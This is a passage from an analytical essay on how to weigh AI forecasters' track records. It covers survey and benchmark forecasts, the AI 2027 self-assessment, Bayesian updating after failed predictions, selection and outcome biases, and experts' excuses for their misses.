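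This is evidence against the claim that better forecasters have already shown the risk to be large or small. It is weaker evidence that forecasting skill is uninformative about the long term. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and luck in the scores weakens any correlation. If half the variation in accuracy were luck, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.14, and the study would probably miss it. The scores also combine forecasts about AI, hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and people who are good at forecasting one may not be good at forecasting another.

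A second set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the domain experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Most of the XPT's participants, who made their forecasts in 2022, did not expect much from AI. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest surveyed a very different group of 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter to forecast the coming year. Of these, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

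Epoch AI compared the survey respondents' median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was still open.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research, human experts' baseline = 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
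| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Cybench was the clearest miss, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons in forecasters' written explanations. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks because it combined two opposite errors. The median forecast of people who answered before o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median of those who answered later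 was about 10% above it.

These forecasters expected more from AI than almost anyone, yet they predicted only about half the revenue. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI puts the three companies' combined revenue at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold.

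They were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. Participants could add a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, compared with about 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where participants were slightly too cautious.

Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecast was a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many participants doubted that models could give much help to people without expertise in such weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels. These levels depend on the company's judgement as well as on what its models can do, so they measure progress less directly than test scores do.

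Epoch AI also compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The early group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. It was slightly less accurate on the tests related to AI research, averaging −0.014 points against the later group's +0.059 on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

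The difference is small partly because people can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ mainly over how closely benchmark results track progress towards general intelligence. Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. The comparison also included few real sceptics. Because 90% of participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, the results can't show whether someone who expects it in 2100 would have done better or worse.

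### Predictions that people volunteered

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 from public posts and interviews. Nine overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that AI would be able to prove theorems as well as he could. An anonymous account predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, but the best result was 37.2%.

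Taylor herself underestimated language models in 2023, when she thought they might solve a particular word puzzle but would probably fail at a similar task that is easy for people. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising claims about AI, correctly predicted that no system would solve more than four of the tasks he had set in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. A prediction that most researchers would stop using a popular training method was partly right.

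Some of the nine misses are less clear than others. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense" because she doesn't think the number of lines is a useful measure. Another person gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. None did, but a single failure doesn't show that 60% was overconfident.

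Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample and points out that people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. That effect could be strong even in a group whose private expectations are unbiased. If 50 of 100 people expect too much and 50 expect too little, and 20 of the first group but two of the second publish a dated prediction, 91% of the published predictions will be too high. The collection is therefore good evidence that bold public claims about the next year usually fail, but not that AI experts as a whole expect too much.

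The short deadlines also favoured people like Marcus. Dramatic events are rare in any one year, so a commentator who always predicts that none will happen will usually be right, like Sempere's forecaster who gives pandemics no chance.

### How fast was *AI 2027*?

A detailed scenario gives critics more to check than a single bold claim. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment published by the AI Futures Project in early 2026, gives each of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It found that, overall, progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

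That number depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly grown as predicted. To keep one subject from dominating, they averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They had an interest in a high score but chose the method that gave a lower one.

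The single figure also combines very different results:

- **Software repair.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Money.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.
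- **Task length.** The time horizon at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' forecasting model. Compared with the curve they had originally published, which contained an error, the pace was only 0.66.
- **Faster research.** The authors estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research itself, and this estimate was far behind the scenario.

The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the last of these, which the authors had graded at only 17%, mattered most because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low grade came mainly from a mistake about the starting point. For example, if the scenario has the speed-up rising from 20% to 40% while the true figure rises from 5% to 25%, both rise by 20 points. But measured from the scenario's starting point, the real rise is only 5 points out of 20, a grade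 of 25%. The reply is fair about the trend, but a scenario that starts too high still overestimated how useful AI already was.

A larger problem, raised by a reader of Second Thoughts, is that *AI 2027* describes fairly steady progress until early 2027 and then an enormous jump, and accurate predictions about the first part don't establish the second. The grades for 2025 therefore don't test the jump directly. Lifland thinks careful observers will find evidence about the jump before it happens, but he worries that people won't change their minds because there may be no obvious proof.

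By August 2026 the authors had raised their estimate to roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on the measures and how they are averaged (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). Some of the increase may come from a change in what they counted, since they dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one about software repair, and the computing predictions for late 2025. But some measures had also caught up. Lifland wrote under the Second Thoughts article that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than before and that valuations, which he had earlier graded at 44% of the predicted pace, were now about on trend.

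The largest error in the new grading was overestimating how much the public cares about AI, a mistake the AI Digest participants also made. The authors suspect they chose a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier but the survey they used shows no change. They also judged the section on mid-2026 mostly wrong. It predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together and prioritize computing power, and they found no sign that this had happened.

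### Panels that events keep overtaking

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, has so far repeated the XPT's error on benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

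A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the previous best models had solved one each, or three in total. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. That is a real error, but 15 problems are too few to measure its size well.

In spring 2026, LEAP's participants forecast the length of the longest software tasks that any AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That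 result was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

The panel has also raised its expectations of AI's effects. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though 74% of individuals stayed within a point of their first answer.

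Larger surveys of AI researchers have also shifted toward earlier dates. AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, which it defines almost exactly as AI Digest did. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the latest round, gives median dates of 2061 from the 2016 survey, 2059 from 2022, 2047 from 2023 and 2042 from December 2024. Over those eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

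These changes mean that researchers in later rounds thought the dates from earlier rounds were too late. Nobody knows the right date, so the changes can't be scored as errors. The rounds also drew on different respondents. For the latest one, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 replies. It thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less in the venues where it looks for researchers.

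Question wording affects researchers' forecasts more than eight years of news did. In the latest survey round, researchers gave 2042 as the date by which machines could do every task and 2098 as the date by which they could take over every occupation, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that different wordings produce substantially different answers in such surveys. If high-level machine intelligence arrives in 2060, the same researchers will have been 18 years too early on the first question and might still be decades too late on the second.

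### Why the collections point in different directions

The kind of question only partly explains which way forecasters erred. On benchmarks alone, the XPT's participants were too low, AI Digest's were roughly right, and the person who predicted 75% on Humanity's Last Exam was far too high. Participants in the XPT and AI Digest's survey answered questions that somebody else had set, whether or not they had anything striking to say. The person who predicted 75% chose both the test and the number, and Taylor noticed the prediction because someone had published it.

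The choice of questions also biases the results. Organisers tend to ask about benchmarks that current systems fail and companies are trying to pass, because a test that AI has mastered or that nobody works on makes a dull question. Scores on such benchmarks have room to rise and companies are working to raise them, so people who expect business as usual are likely to forecast too low. AI Digest also wanted to track the view of the future in *AI 2027*, so about half its questions concerned skills related to AI research. Someone who expected AI to become good at programming but of little use to most businesses would have had few chances to score points for the second belief.

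The surveys also had different participants. When asked almost the same question about high-level machine intelligence within a few months of each other, AI Digest's forecasters gave a median of 2030 and AI Impacts' researchers gave a median of 2042. Subscribers to a newsletter about AI progress are not a random sample of people who know about AI. Timing differed too, since the XPT's forecasters had not yet seen ChatGPT, whereas AI Digest's had two years' experience of it. But timing can't explain why LEAP's experts still gave forecasts that were too low for a programming benchmark in late 2025.

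People have underestimated some of AI's effects on the world and overestimated others. Even enthusiasts expected far too little revenue, so the errors don't fit a simple rule that people underestimate what AI can do on tests and overestimate its effects on the world. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue but overestimated its valuation and how much AI was speeding up research. The Second Thoughts article describes current revenue as extremely high for such a young technology but still low for systems with such good test scores. Both judgements can be right, because they compare revenue with different things.

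| Forecasters | Kind of question | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI benchmarks | Much too low |
| Domain experts, 2022 | AI benchmarks | Too low, but by less |
| Both groups, 2022 | Climate technology | Too high, the experts by more |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Hard programming problems | Too low |
| AI Digest participants, 2025 | AI benchmarks | About right, except for cybersecurity |
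| AI Digest participants, 2025 | AI companies' revenue | Too low by almost half |
| AI Digest participants, 2025 | Public concern about technology | Too high |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | Overall pace of progress | Too fast |
| People who volunteered predictions | Dramatic events within a year or two | Mostly too high |

A worried adviser and a sceptical one could each find rows in this table that count against the other's view. The table lacks the forecasts that would do most to settle their disagreement. None of these collections includes many forecasts from committed sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, so we don't know how accurate those sceptics are on the same questions. One of Taylor's readers suggested collecting every checkable prediction that the hundred or so most influential AI commentators had made over the past couple of years, including the cautious ones that nobody remembers.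 The commentators would still have chosen their own questions, but the collection would include low forecasts as well as high ones.

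## How much a failed prediction should count against its author

A listener with a complete record of a commentator's predictions would still have to decide how much the failures should reduce their trust. Bayes' rule, which Goldman applied to experts who agree with one another, works here too. The listener compares how likely the failure would have been if the commentator were reliable with how likely it would have been if the commentator were unreliable.

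### What a miss is worth

Suppose an expert says she is 90% sure of something and it doesn't happen. Beforehand, a listener thought she was equally likely to be calibrated, meaning 90% of such claims come true, or overconfident, meaning only 60% do. A calibrated expert would miss such a claim 10% of the time and an overconfident one 40% of the time, so the miss is four times as likely if she is overconfident. The listener's estimate of the chance that she is calibrated should therefore fall from 50% to 20%.

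A success is weaker evidence than a miss. It is only one and a half times as likely if the expert is calibrated as if she is not, so she needs three or four successes to offset one miss. The table shows how likely she is to be calibrated after ten claims made with 90% confidence, and what probability her next such claim should then be given.

| Misses in ten claims | Chance that she is calibrated | Probability for her next 90% claim |
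|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 89% |
| 1 | 91% | 87% |
| 2 | 62% | 78% |
| 3 | 21% | 66% |
| 4 | 4% | 61% |

An expert who has missed two out of ten predictions therefore deserves more trust than one nobody has checked. If the listener had heard only about the two misses, he would have put the chance that she is calibrated at just 6%.

A miss also changes his opinion of the expert more than it changes how much he should rely on her next prediction. Before he knew anything about her record, he should have given a claim she made with 90% confidence a probability of 75%, halfway between 90% and 60%. After one miss, he should give the next such claim 66%.

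The result depends on how confident she was. If she had said 99% and missed, and the alternative were still that such claims come true 60% of the time, the chance that she is calibrated would fall from 50% to about 2%. If she had said 60%, and the alternative were that her 60% claims come true half the time, that chance would fall only to 44%. When a commentator says only "AI won't do this", how much a failure should count against her depends heavily on whether the listener takes her to mean 90% or 99%.

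The listener's starting opinion also matters. If he was 90% sure that the expert was calibrated, he should still be 69% sure after one of her 90%-confidence predictions fails. Her admirers and critics can therefore interpret the same failure correctly and still disagree about her, although a longer record should bring their opinions closer.

### The misses people remember

If a hundred perfectly calibrated experts each make ten claims at 90% confidence, about a hundred of those claims will fail, and about seven of the experts will miss three or more times. A critic could fill a long article with these failures even though none of the experts was overconfident. Garfinkel acknowledged that his examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes have this weakness.

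Successes are just as easy to select. In an episode of Freakonomics, the economist Steven Levitt recalls that his mother, a self-proclaimed psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in fifteen years and talked a lot about those two. Levitt argues that people whose wild predictions come true have a strong incentive to remind everyone, while usually nobody gains much from listing the failures. AI forecasting is a partial exception, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is do gain from listing each other's failures. An outsider may then hear about one side's best predictions from its supporters and its worst from its opponents, and never learn how many predictions it made.

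In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies whose founders had all dropped out of college, or had all graduated, and asked them to bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased but were still misled by them. A reader who knows that a list of an expert's failed AI predictions is one-sided may likewise still trust that expert too little.

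### Ten misses with one cause

The table of ten claims assumes that each could fail independently. Suppose an expert gave AI a 90% chance of still failing each of ten tests at the end of the year, and AI passed them all. If the ten claims were independent, an overconfident expert would be about a million times as likely as a calibrated one to get that result. But if the general pace of AI progress decided all ten, they count as a single miss, and the chance that she is calibrated falls only to 20%.

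Real cases usually lie between these extremes. Roughly, *n* correlated forecasts are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Ten forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones if the correlation is 0.8, and about 1.8 if it is 0.5.

The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for warning in 2006 of the coming housing bust and recession. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, lists some of his later failures. In January 2009 Roubini predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year at almost $80. In March he predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115. Both predictions could have come from a single mistake, expecting the slump to last longer than it did. Keohane also chose which failures to list, so we can't tell from them how often Roubini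 was wrong.

A single cause can lead many forecasters to make the same error, just as it can produce errors on many questions. The economist Dean Baker recalls that none of the Blue Chip 50, a panel of professional forecasters, predicted the 2001 recession in the autumn before it. A miss shared by the whole panel is a reason to doubt its next forecast, but not a reason to prefer one member to another. Forecasters who are wrong together tend to escape blame. Levitt points out that pension fund managers have an incentive to do what other managers do, since nobody can fault them much for a mistake that everyone made. In AI forecasting, someone who shared the general view that language models would improve slowly may have lost less credibility than someone who made one unusual prediction that failed.

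A group's average forecast can change too slowly even when most of its members overreact to news. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found this pattern among economic forecasters. Suppose ten forecasters each learn a different piece of news, and each piece justifies raising the growth forecast by 0.1 points. Each forecaster overreacts and raises hers by 0.15, so the average rises by 0.15. Someone who knew all ten pieces would raise the forecast by a full point. If AI forecasters behave the same way, a dissenter can be right that the consensus is moving too slowly and still make a forecast that is too extreme.

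### Correcting a forecast instead of discarding it

When ten forecasts fail in the same direction, a listener knows which way to adjust the next one, just as he could subtract 30 points from each of Clara's forecasts in the earlier example because he knew her bias.

Even people who are reliably wrong can be informative. *Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2017) identified customers who systematically buy new products that flop. The more of a new product these customers buy, the less likely it is to succeed. By the same logic, an expert who was wrong on nine out of ten yes/no questions would be more useful than one who was wrong on five, if the questions were independent and the pattern continued.

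The size of the correction is harder to estimate than its direction. Suppose experts' lasting biases in forecasting test scores are typically about 20 points, too high or too low, and luck in any one period of AI progress typically shifts results by another 20. If an expert's forecasts for one period were 20 points too low on average, bias and luck are equally plausible explanations, so the best estimate of her lasting bias is half the error, or 10 points. If her forecasts were 20 points too low on average over nine separate periods, luck would mostly have cancelled out, and the best estimate would be 18. Ten tests in one year don't count as ten periods if one burst of progress drove all the scores.

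Correcting for an expert's bias can also do harm. She may already have adjusted for it, in which case the listener would correct the same error twice. The bias may be limited to one subject. AI Digest's participants, for example, expected too little revenue for AI companies but too much public concern about technology. Other people may not share the bias. Raising benchmark forecasts would have helped both the XPT's participants and LEAP's experts, but it would have made several accurate ones in AI Digest's survey worse. Correction is safest when the error has recurred in the same person's forecasts on the same subject, including the most recent ones.

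### When a famous success is a warning sign

A successful prediction, like a failed one, can mean less than it seems to. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derive this from a mathematical model of forecasting and support it with two laboratory experiments and data from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists.

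Suppose there is a 5% chance of a financial crash each year. A rash forecaster predicts one in half of all years, with no idea which years are dangerous. A careful forecaster predicts one in only 2% of years and is right half the time. On average, this is what happens over a hundred years:

| Forecaster | Crashes predicted | Correct predictions | False alarms | Crashes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
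| Rash | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Careful | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The rash forecaster correctly predicts two and a half times as many crashes. If both kinds of forecaster are equally common and a listener knows only that someone predicted the latest crash, there is a 71% chance that this person is a rash forecaster.

Denrell and Fang argue that people who use all the available information seldom predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare, while people who overreact to a striking piece of evidence predict them more often. Suppose, for example, that economic growth varies around a known average, and each forecaster sees an early estimate whose errors vary as much as growth itself. If the estimate is four points above average, the best forecast is only two points above, because on average half of the difference is noise. Someone who takes the estimate at face value will have twice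 the average squared error of someone who makes this adjustment, but will correctly predict about ten times as many of the outcomes that are more than two standard deviations above average.

The survey data covered July 2002 to July 2005. Every six months, about 50 economists forecast figures such as inflation and unemployment. Freakonomics reports that Fang examined seven consecutive surveys. According to Keohane, the researchers counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the economist with the most correct extreme predictions (six) had the worst record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

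Sung Won Sohn, who came first in the last of these surveys, had predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, which convinced him that consumers must have money to spend. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds. The Wall Street Journal congratulated him and four other economists for their forecasts of January 2024, in an article excerpted by the National Association of REALTORS. That does little to restore his reputation, because anyone who stayed on a panel of 50 for twenty years would expect to finish in the top five about twice by luck.

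Denrell also said the laboratory experiments confirmed the result. Participants whose wild bets paid off were, on average, the worst predictors. He attributed the wild bets to personality traits, such as a tolerance for risk and for disagreeing with others.

Three years of one survey is a small base for a general rule, and outcomes counted as extreme even when they were fairly close to the average forecast, such as inflation of 3% when the average forecast was 2.5%. A bold forecast also may not reflect the forecaster's real judgement. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) studies the same newspaper's panel in light of research suggesting that professionals may have incentives to make more extreme forecasts than accuracy alone would justify. An economist who wants attention may publish a figure she doesn't quite believe. Listeners should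 discount the figure whether or not she believes it, but if she doesn't, her private opinion might be better than her record.

Evidence from another panel supports Denrell and Fang's findings. In *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance*, Deaves, Lei and Schröder found that weak forecasters of the German stock market gave more extreme forecasts and ranges that contained the actual result less often. Removing people with a history of extreme forecasts made the panel more accurate. Organisers could try this before many questions had resolved, because they can immediately see how far a forecast is from the average. This would be risky for AI benchmark forecasts, because the average has often been too low and the filter might remove the people who correctly expected higher scores.

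Denrell goes further and says that successful bold predictions are no evidence of competence, and that even two of them are more likely to be a fluke. This is too strong if the listener knows how many bold predictions the person made. In the crash example, the careful forecaster's predictions are right 50% of the time and the rash one's 5%. If each makes only two predictions, the careful forecaster is a hundred times as likely to get both right. The warning also depends on how rash the rash forecasters are. If they predicted a crash in fewer than a fifth of all years, they would make fewer correct predictions than the careful one, and a famous success would count in the forecaster's favour. So anyone who admires a person for foreseeing a breakthrough in AI should find out how many other breakthroughs that person predicted.

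### Judging a forecast by its outcome

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision or forecast by how things turned out, without asking whether it was reasonable at the time. Denrell gives the example of people who said that Elvis or the Beatles would not succeed. The information available then probably supported their predictions, but others later dug up their remarks and made them look foolish.

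Readers of *The General Factor Of Correctness*, a post on Slate Star Codex, discussed two old predictions about Antarctica. Aristotle proposed that there might be land around the South Pole. In 1814, after voyages ever further south had found none, the explorer Matthew Flinders wrote that an Antarctic continent had "no probability". One reader thought that Flinders had better reasons for his false belief than Aristotle had for his true one. Another argued that if we know nothing about someone's reasons for a belief, learning that it was true should make us think it more likely that they had good evidence. Both are right, and the truth of the belief matters less as we learn more about the reasons. A third objection was that Flinders sounded too sure, since much of the far south was still unexplored. He could reasonably have thought a continent unlikely, but not impossible. Critics of a failed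 AI forecast can likewise judge its direction separately from its confidence.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was predictable. Now that AI systems have won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, an 8% forecast can look absurd, though Yudkowsky's more accurate forecast was only 16%. The best protection is to read what other informed people wrote before the event, because memories of what everyone expected tend to shift towards what happened.

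Some ways of choosing which forecasts to examine have the same effect as these biases. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues warn in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017) that public discussion concentrates on forecasts of extreme events, and that scoring only the cases where one occurred can discredit skilful forecasters. If a crash has a 5% chance of happening each year, the correct forecast is 5% every year. In years with a crash, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, while someone who always says 100% gets a perfect zero. Over all years, the correct forecast averages 0.05 and the 100% forecast averages 0.95. Asking only who foresaw AI's biggest surprises therefore favours people who always expect one. People who never expect one get the same advantage if we ask only who resisted the hype that failed.

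Yes/no questions can also distort comparisons between forecasters. Suppose one person expects AI to score 49% on a test, another expects 90%, and the result is 51%. If the question was whether the score would reach 50%, only the second person was right, even though the first person's estimate was far closer.

Finally, some questions are harder than others. A Brier score of 0.30 is good on questions where other forecasters averaged 0.40 and bad where they averaged 0.20. Comparing people who answered the same questions at the same time removes most of this problem. *The General Factor Of Correctness* similarly proposes scoring people's controversial beliefs only where they depart from expert consensus, since anyone can be right by repeating the consensus. For probabilities, a listener can divide the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome by the probability the panel gave it. If an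 expert said 40% and the panel said 10%, her standing relative to the panel quadruples if the event happens and falls to two thirds of what it was if it doesn't. If she agreed with the panel, her standing stays the same either way.

The same post asks whether people who are right in one field tend to be right in others. Its author roughly measured calibration using a survey of LessWrong readers and found that it correlated with their opinions on several unrelated subjects, but the correlations were at most about 0.13, or less than 2% of the variation. AI Impacts' *Forecasting methodology* puts past performance in the same broad domain at the top of its list of factors associated with successful forecasting. An AI expert's mistakes about economics or medicine should therefore count for little when she forecasts AI.

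### How long does a record need to be?

Keeping records would be pointless if accuracy were mostly luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 world events over two years, and found forecasting skill "surprisingly consistent over time". *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) describes past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy, although knowledge and reasoning ability are also necessary.

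A follow-up competition that IARPA ran in 2018 and 2019 gives some idea of how quickly a record becomes useful. One research team tested its volunteers' reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge before they began. After only 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than all these tests. But in the first season, the number of forecasts a person had made, including updates, was the most informative part of their performance until about 40 questions had resolved, when their accuracy became the better guide. Once 80 questions had resolved, a model combining past performance, test results and demographic details accounted for 34% of the differences in forecasters' later accuracy. Giving more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones, and adjusting for how early people answered, raised this to 57%.

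Even that leaves much of the difference unexplained, in a competition with far more questions than most AI experts have ever answered. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that scores may need a hundred or more questions that resolve soon to be sufficiently reliable, and some organisers can't wait for that many to resolve.

If a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that 90% or only 60% of an expert's 90% claims come true, and the expert is in fact calibrated, it takes about 13 independent claims, on average, to raise the listener's confidence in her calibration from 50% to 95%. If the alternative is that 80% come true, it takes about 80 claims. A short record can therefore expose an expert who is very overconfident, but it can't separate a good forecaster from a slightly better one. Most well-known AI experts have published too few dated claims for the finer comparison, and many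 of those claims aren't independent because they depend on the same trends.

### One expert with a mixed record

Suppose Dana, a computer scientist, is famous for correctly predicting that a celebrated AI gadget would be off the market within a year, when almost nobody else expected it. A listener wants to know how much weight to give her forecasts for next year, so he starts by collecting every dated prediction she has made that he can find.

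Suppose an expert is famous for correctly predicting that a product would disappear within a year, but she made the same prediction about nine other products that survived. If about a tenth of such products disappear within a year anyway, she did no better than someone who picked ten at random, so her one success is no reason to trust her more.

She has also made fourteen claims with 90% confidence, and five failed. If he counted them all together, as if they were independent, he would put the chance that she is calibrated at about 4%. But eight of the claims were about how businesses would use AI, and seven of those came true. On that subject alone, the chance that she is calibrated is 81%, and he should assign a probability of 84% to her next 90% claim about business.

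The other six claims were that AI would still be failing particular tests. Two came true, and four failed because AI improved faster than Dana expected. The chance that she is calibrated on this subject is about 1% if he treats the four failures as separate, and 36% if he treats them as one. Despite that gap, he should treat her next 90% claim about a test similarly in both cases, giving it 60% in the first and 71% in the second.

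He can do better by using the direction of her errors. She had also predicted a score before each test, and the actual scores were on average 20 points higher than her predictions. Because the errors have a common cause, he corrects for only half of that gap. If she predicts 40% on a new test, he expects about 50%. He should not also discount that forecast for overconfidence, because that would penalise her twice for the same failures.

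Next he checks how other people did on the same tests. A panel of experts that forecast them at the time was 15 points too low, so most of Dana's colleagues shared three quarters of her error. Using the panel's forecasts instead of hers would improve accuracy only slightly, and he should raise the panel's next forecast too.

Dana also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, because she sees a 10% chance that AI will far surpass people by then and a 10% chance that this would end in catastrophe. She has underestimated AI's progress before, which gives him a reason to raise the first 10%. If he raises it to 30%, the total becomes 3%. Her record gives him no reason to change the second, since none of her resolved predictions was about what happens after AI surpasses people. Her general accuracy doesn't help him judge it either, as the XPT found no clear relation between participants'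 short-range accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100.

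## What experts do after a failed prediction

Dana will probably have an explanation if someone brings up her four failed claims. She might say that the AI systems barely passed those tests, that a single unforeseeable breakthrough decided all four, or that it was better to doubt too much than to fall for hype. The listener then has to decide whether her explanation should restore any trust. Philip Tetlock catalogued many explanations like these in his long study of political experts.

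### Seven defences

In a review for CXO Advisory, Steve LeCompte lists seven defences from Tetlock's book. Any of them can be true, so a listener needs some way to tell a good reason from an excuse.

| Defence | When it is fair | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The question was a bad test | Its wording missed what the expert was plainly predicting | She objected to the wording before the outcome |
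| An outside shock intervened | The shock broke a condition of the forecast | She stated the condition in advance |
| It almost happened | A small change would have reversed the outcome | A measurement close to the threshold |
| Only the timing was off | The expected steps are happening, but late | Steps she named beforehand, and a new date |
| Nobody could have known | Others with the same information did no better | She gave a cautious probability at the time |
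| It was the right mistake | The opposite error would have cost much more | She compared the two costs beforehand |
| It was bad luck | She had left real room for the other outcome | Her other forecasts at that probability came true about as often as she said |

Most of this evidence has to exist before the outcome is known. For example, an expert who states no conditions on her forecast has accepted the risk that any shock could make it wrong. If ten independent shocks could each do so, and each has a 3% chance of happening, there is a 26% chance that at least one will.

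Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their views with how far Bayes' rule required them to. After a failed forecast, the hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, moved 19% of the required distance, while the more eclectic foxes moved 59%. After a successful forecast, the hedgehogs moved 80% and the foxes 60%. Suppose a success should raise an expert's confidence in her theory by 20 points and a failure should lower it by 20. After one of each, a fox's confidence is almost unchanged. A hedgehog has gained 16 points and lost about 4, so she is about 12 points more confident, although the evidence was balanced. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) likewise found that experts who strongly preferred simple explanations were the most overconfident and the most likely to cling to old beliefs.

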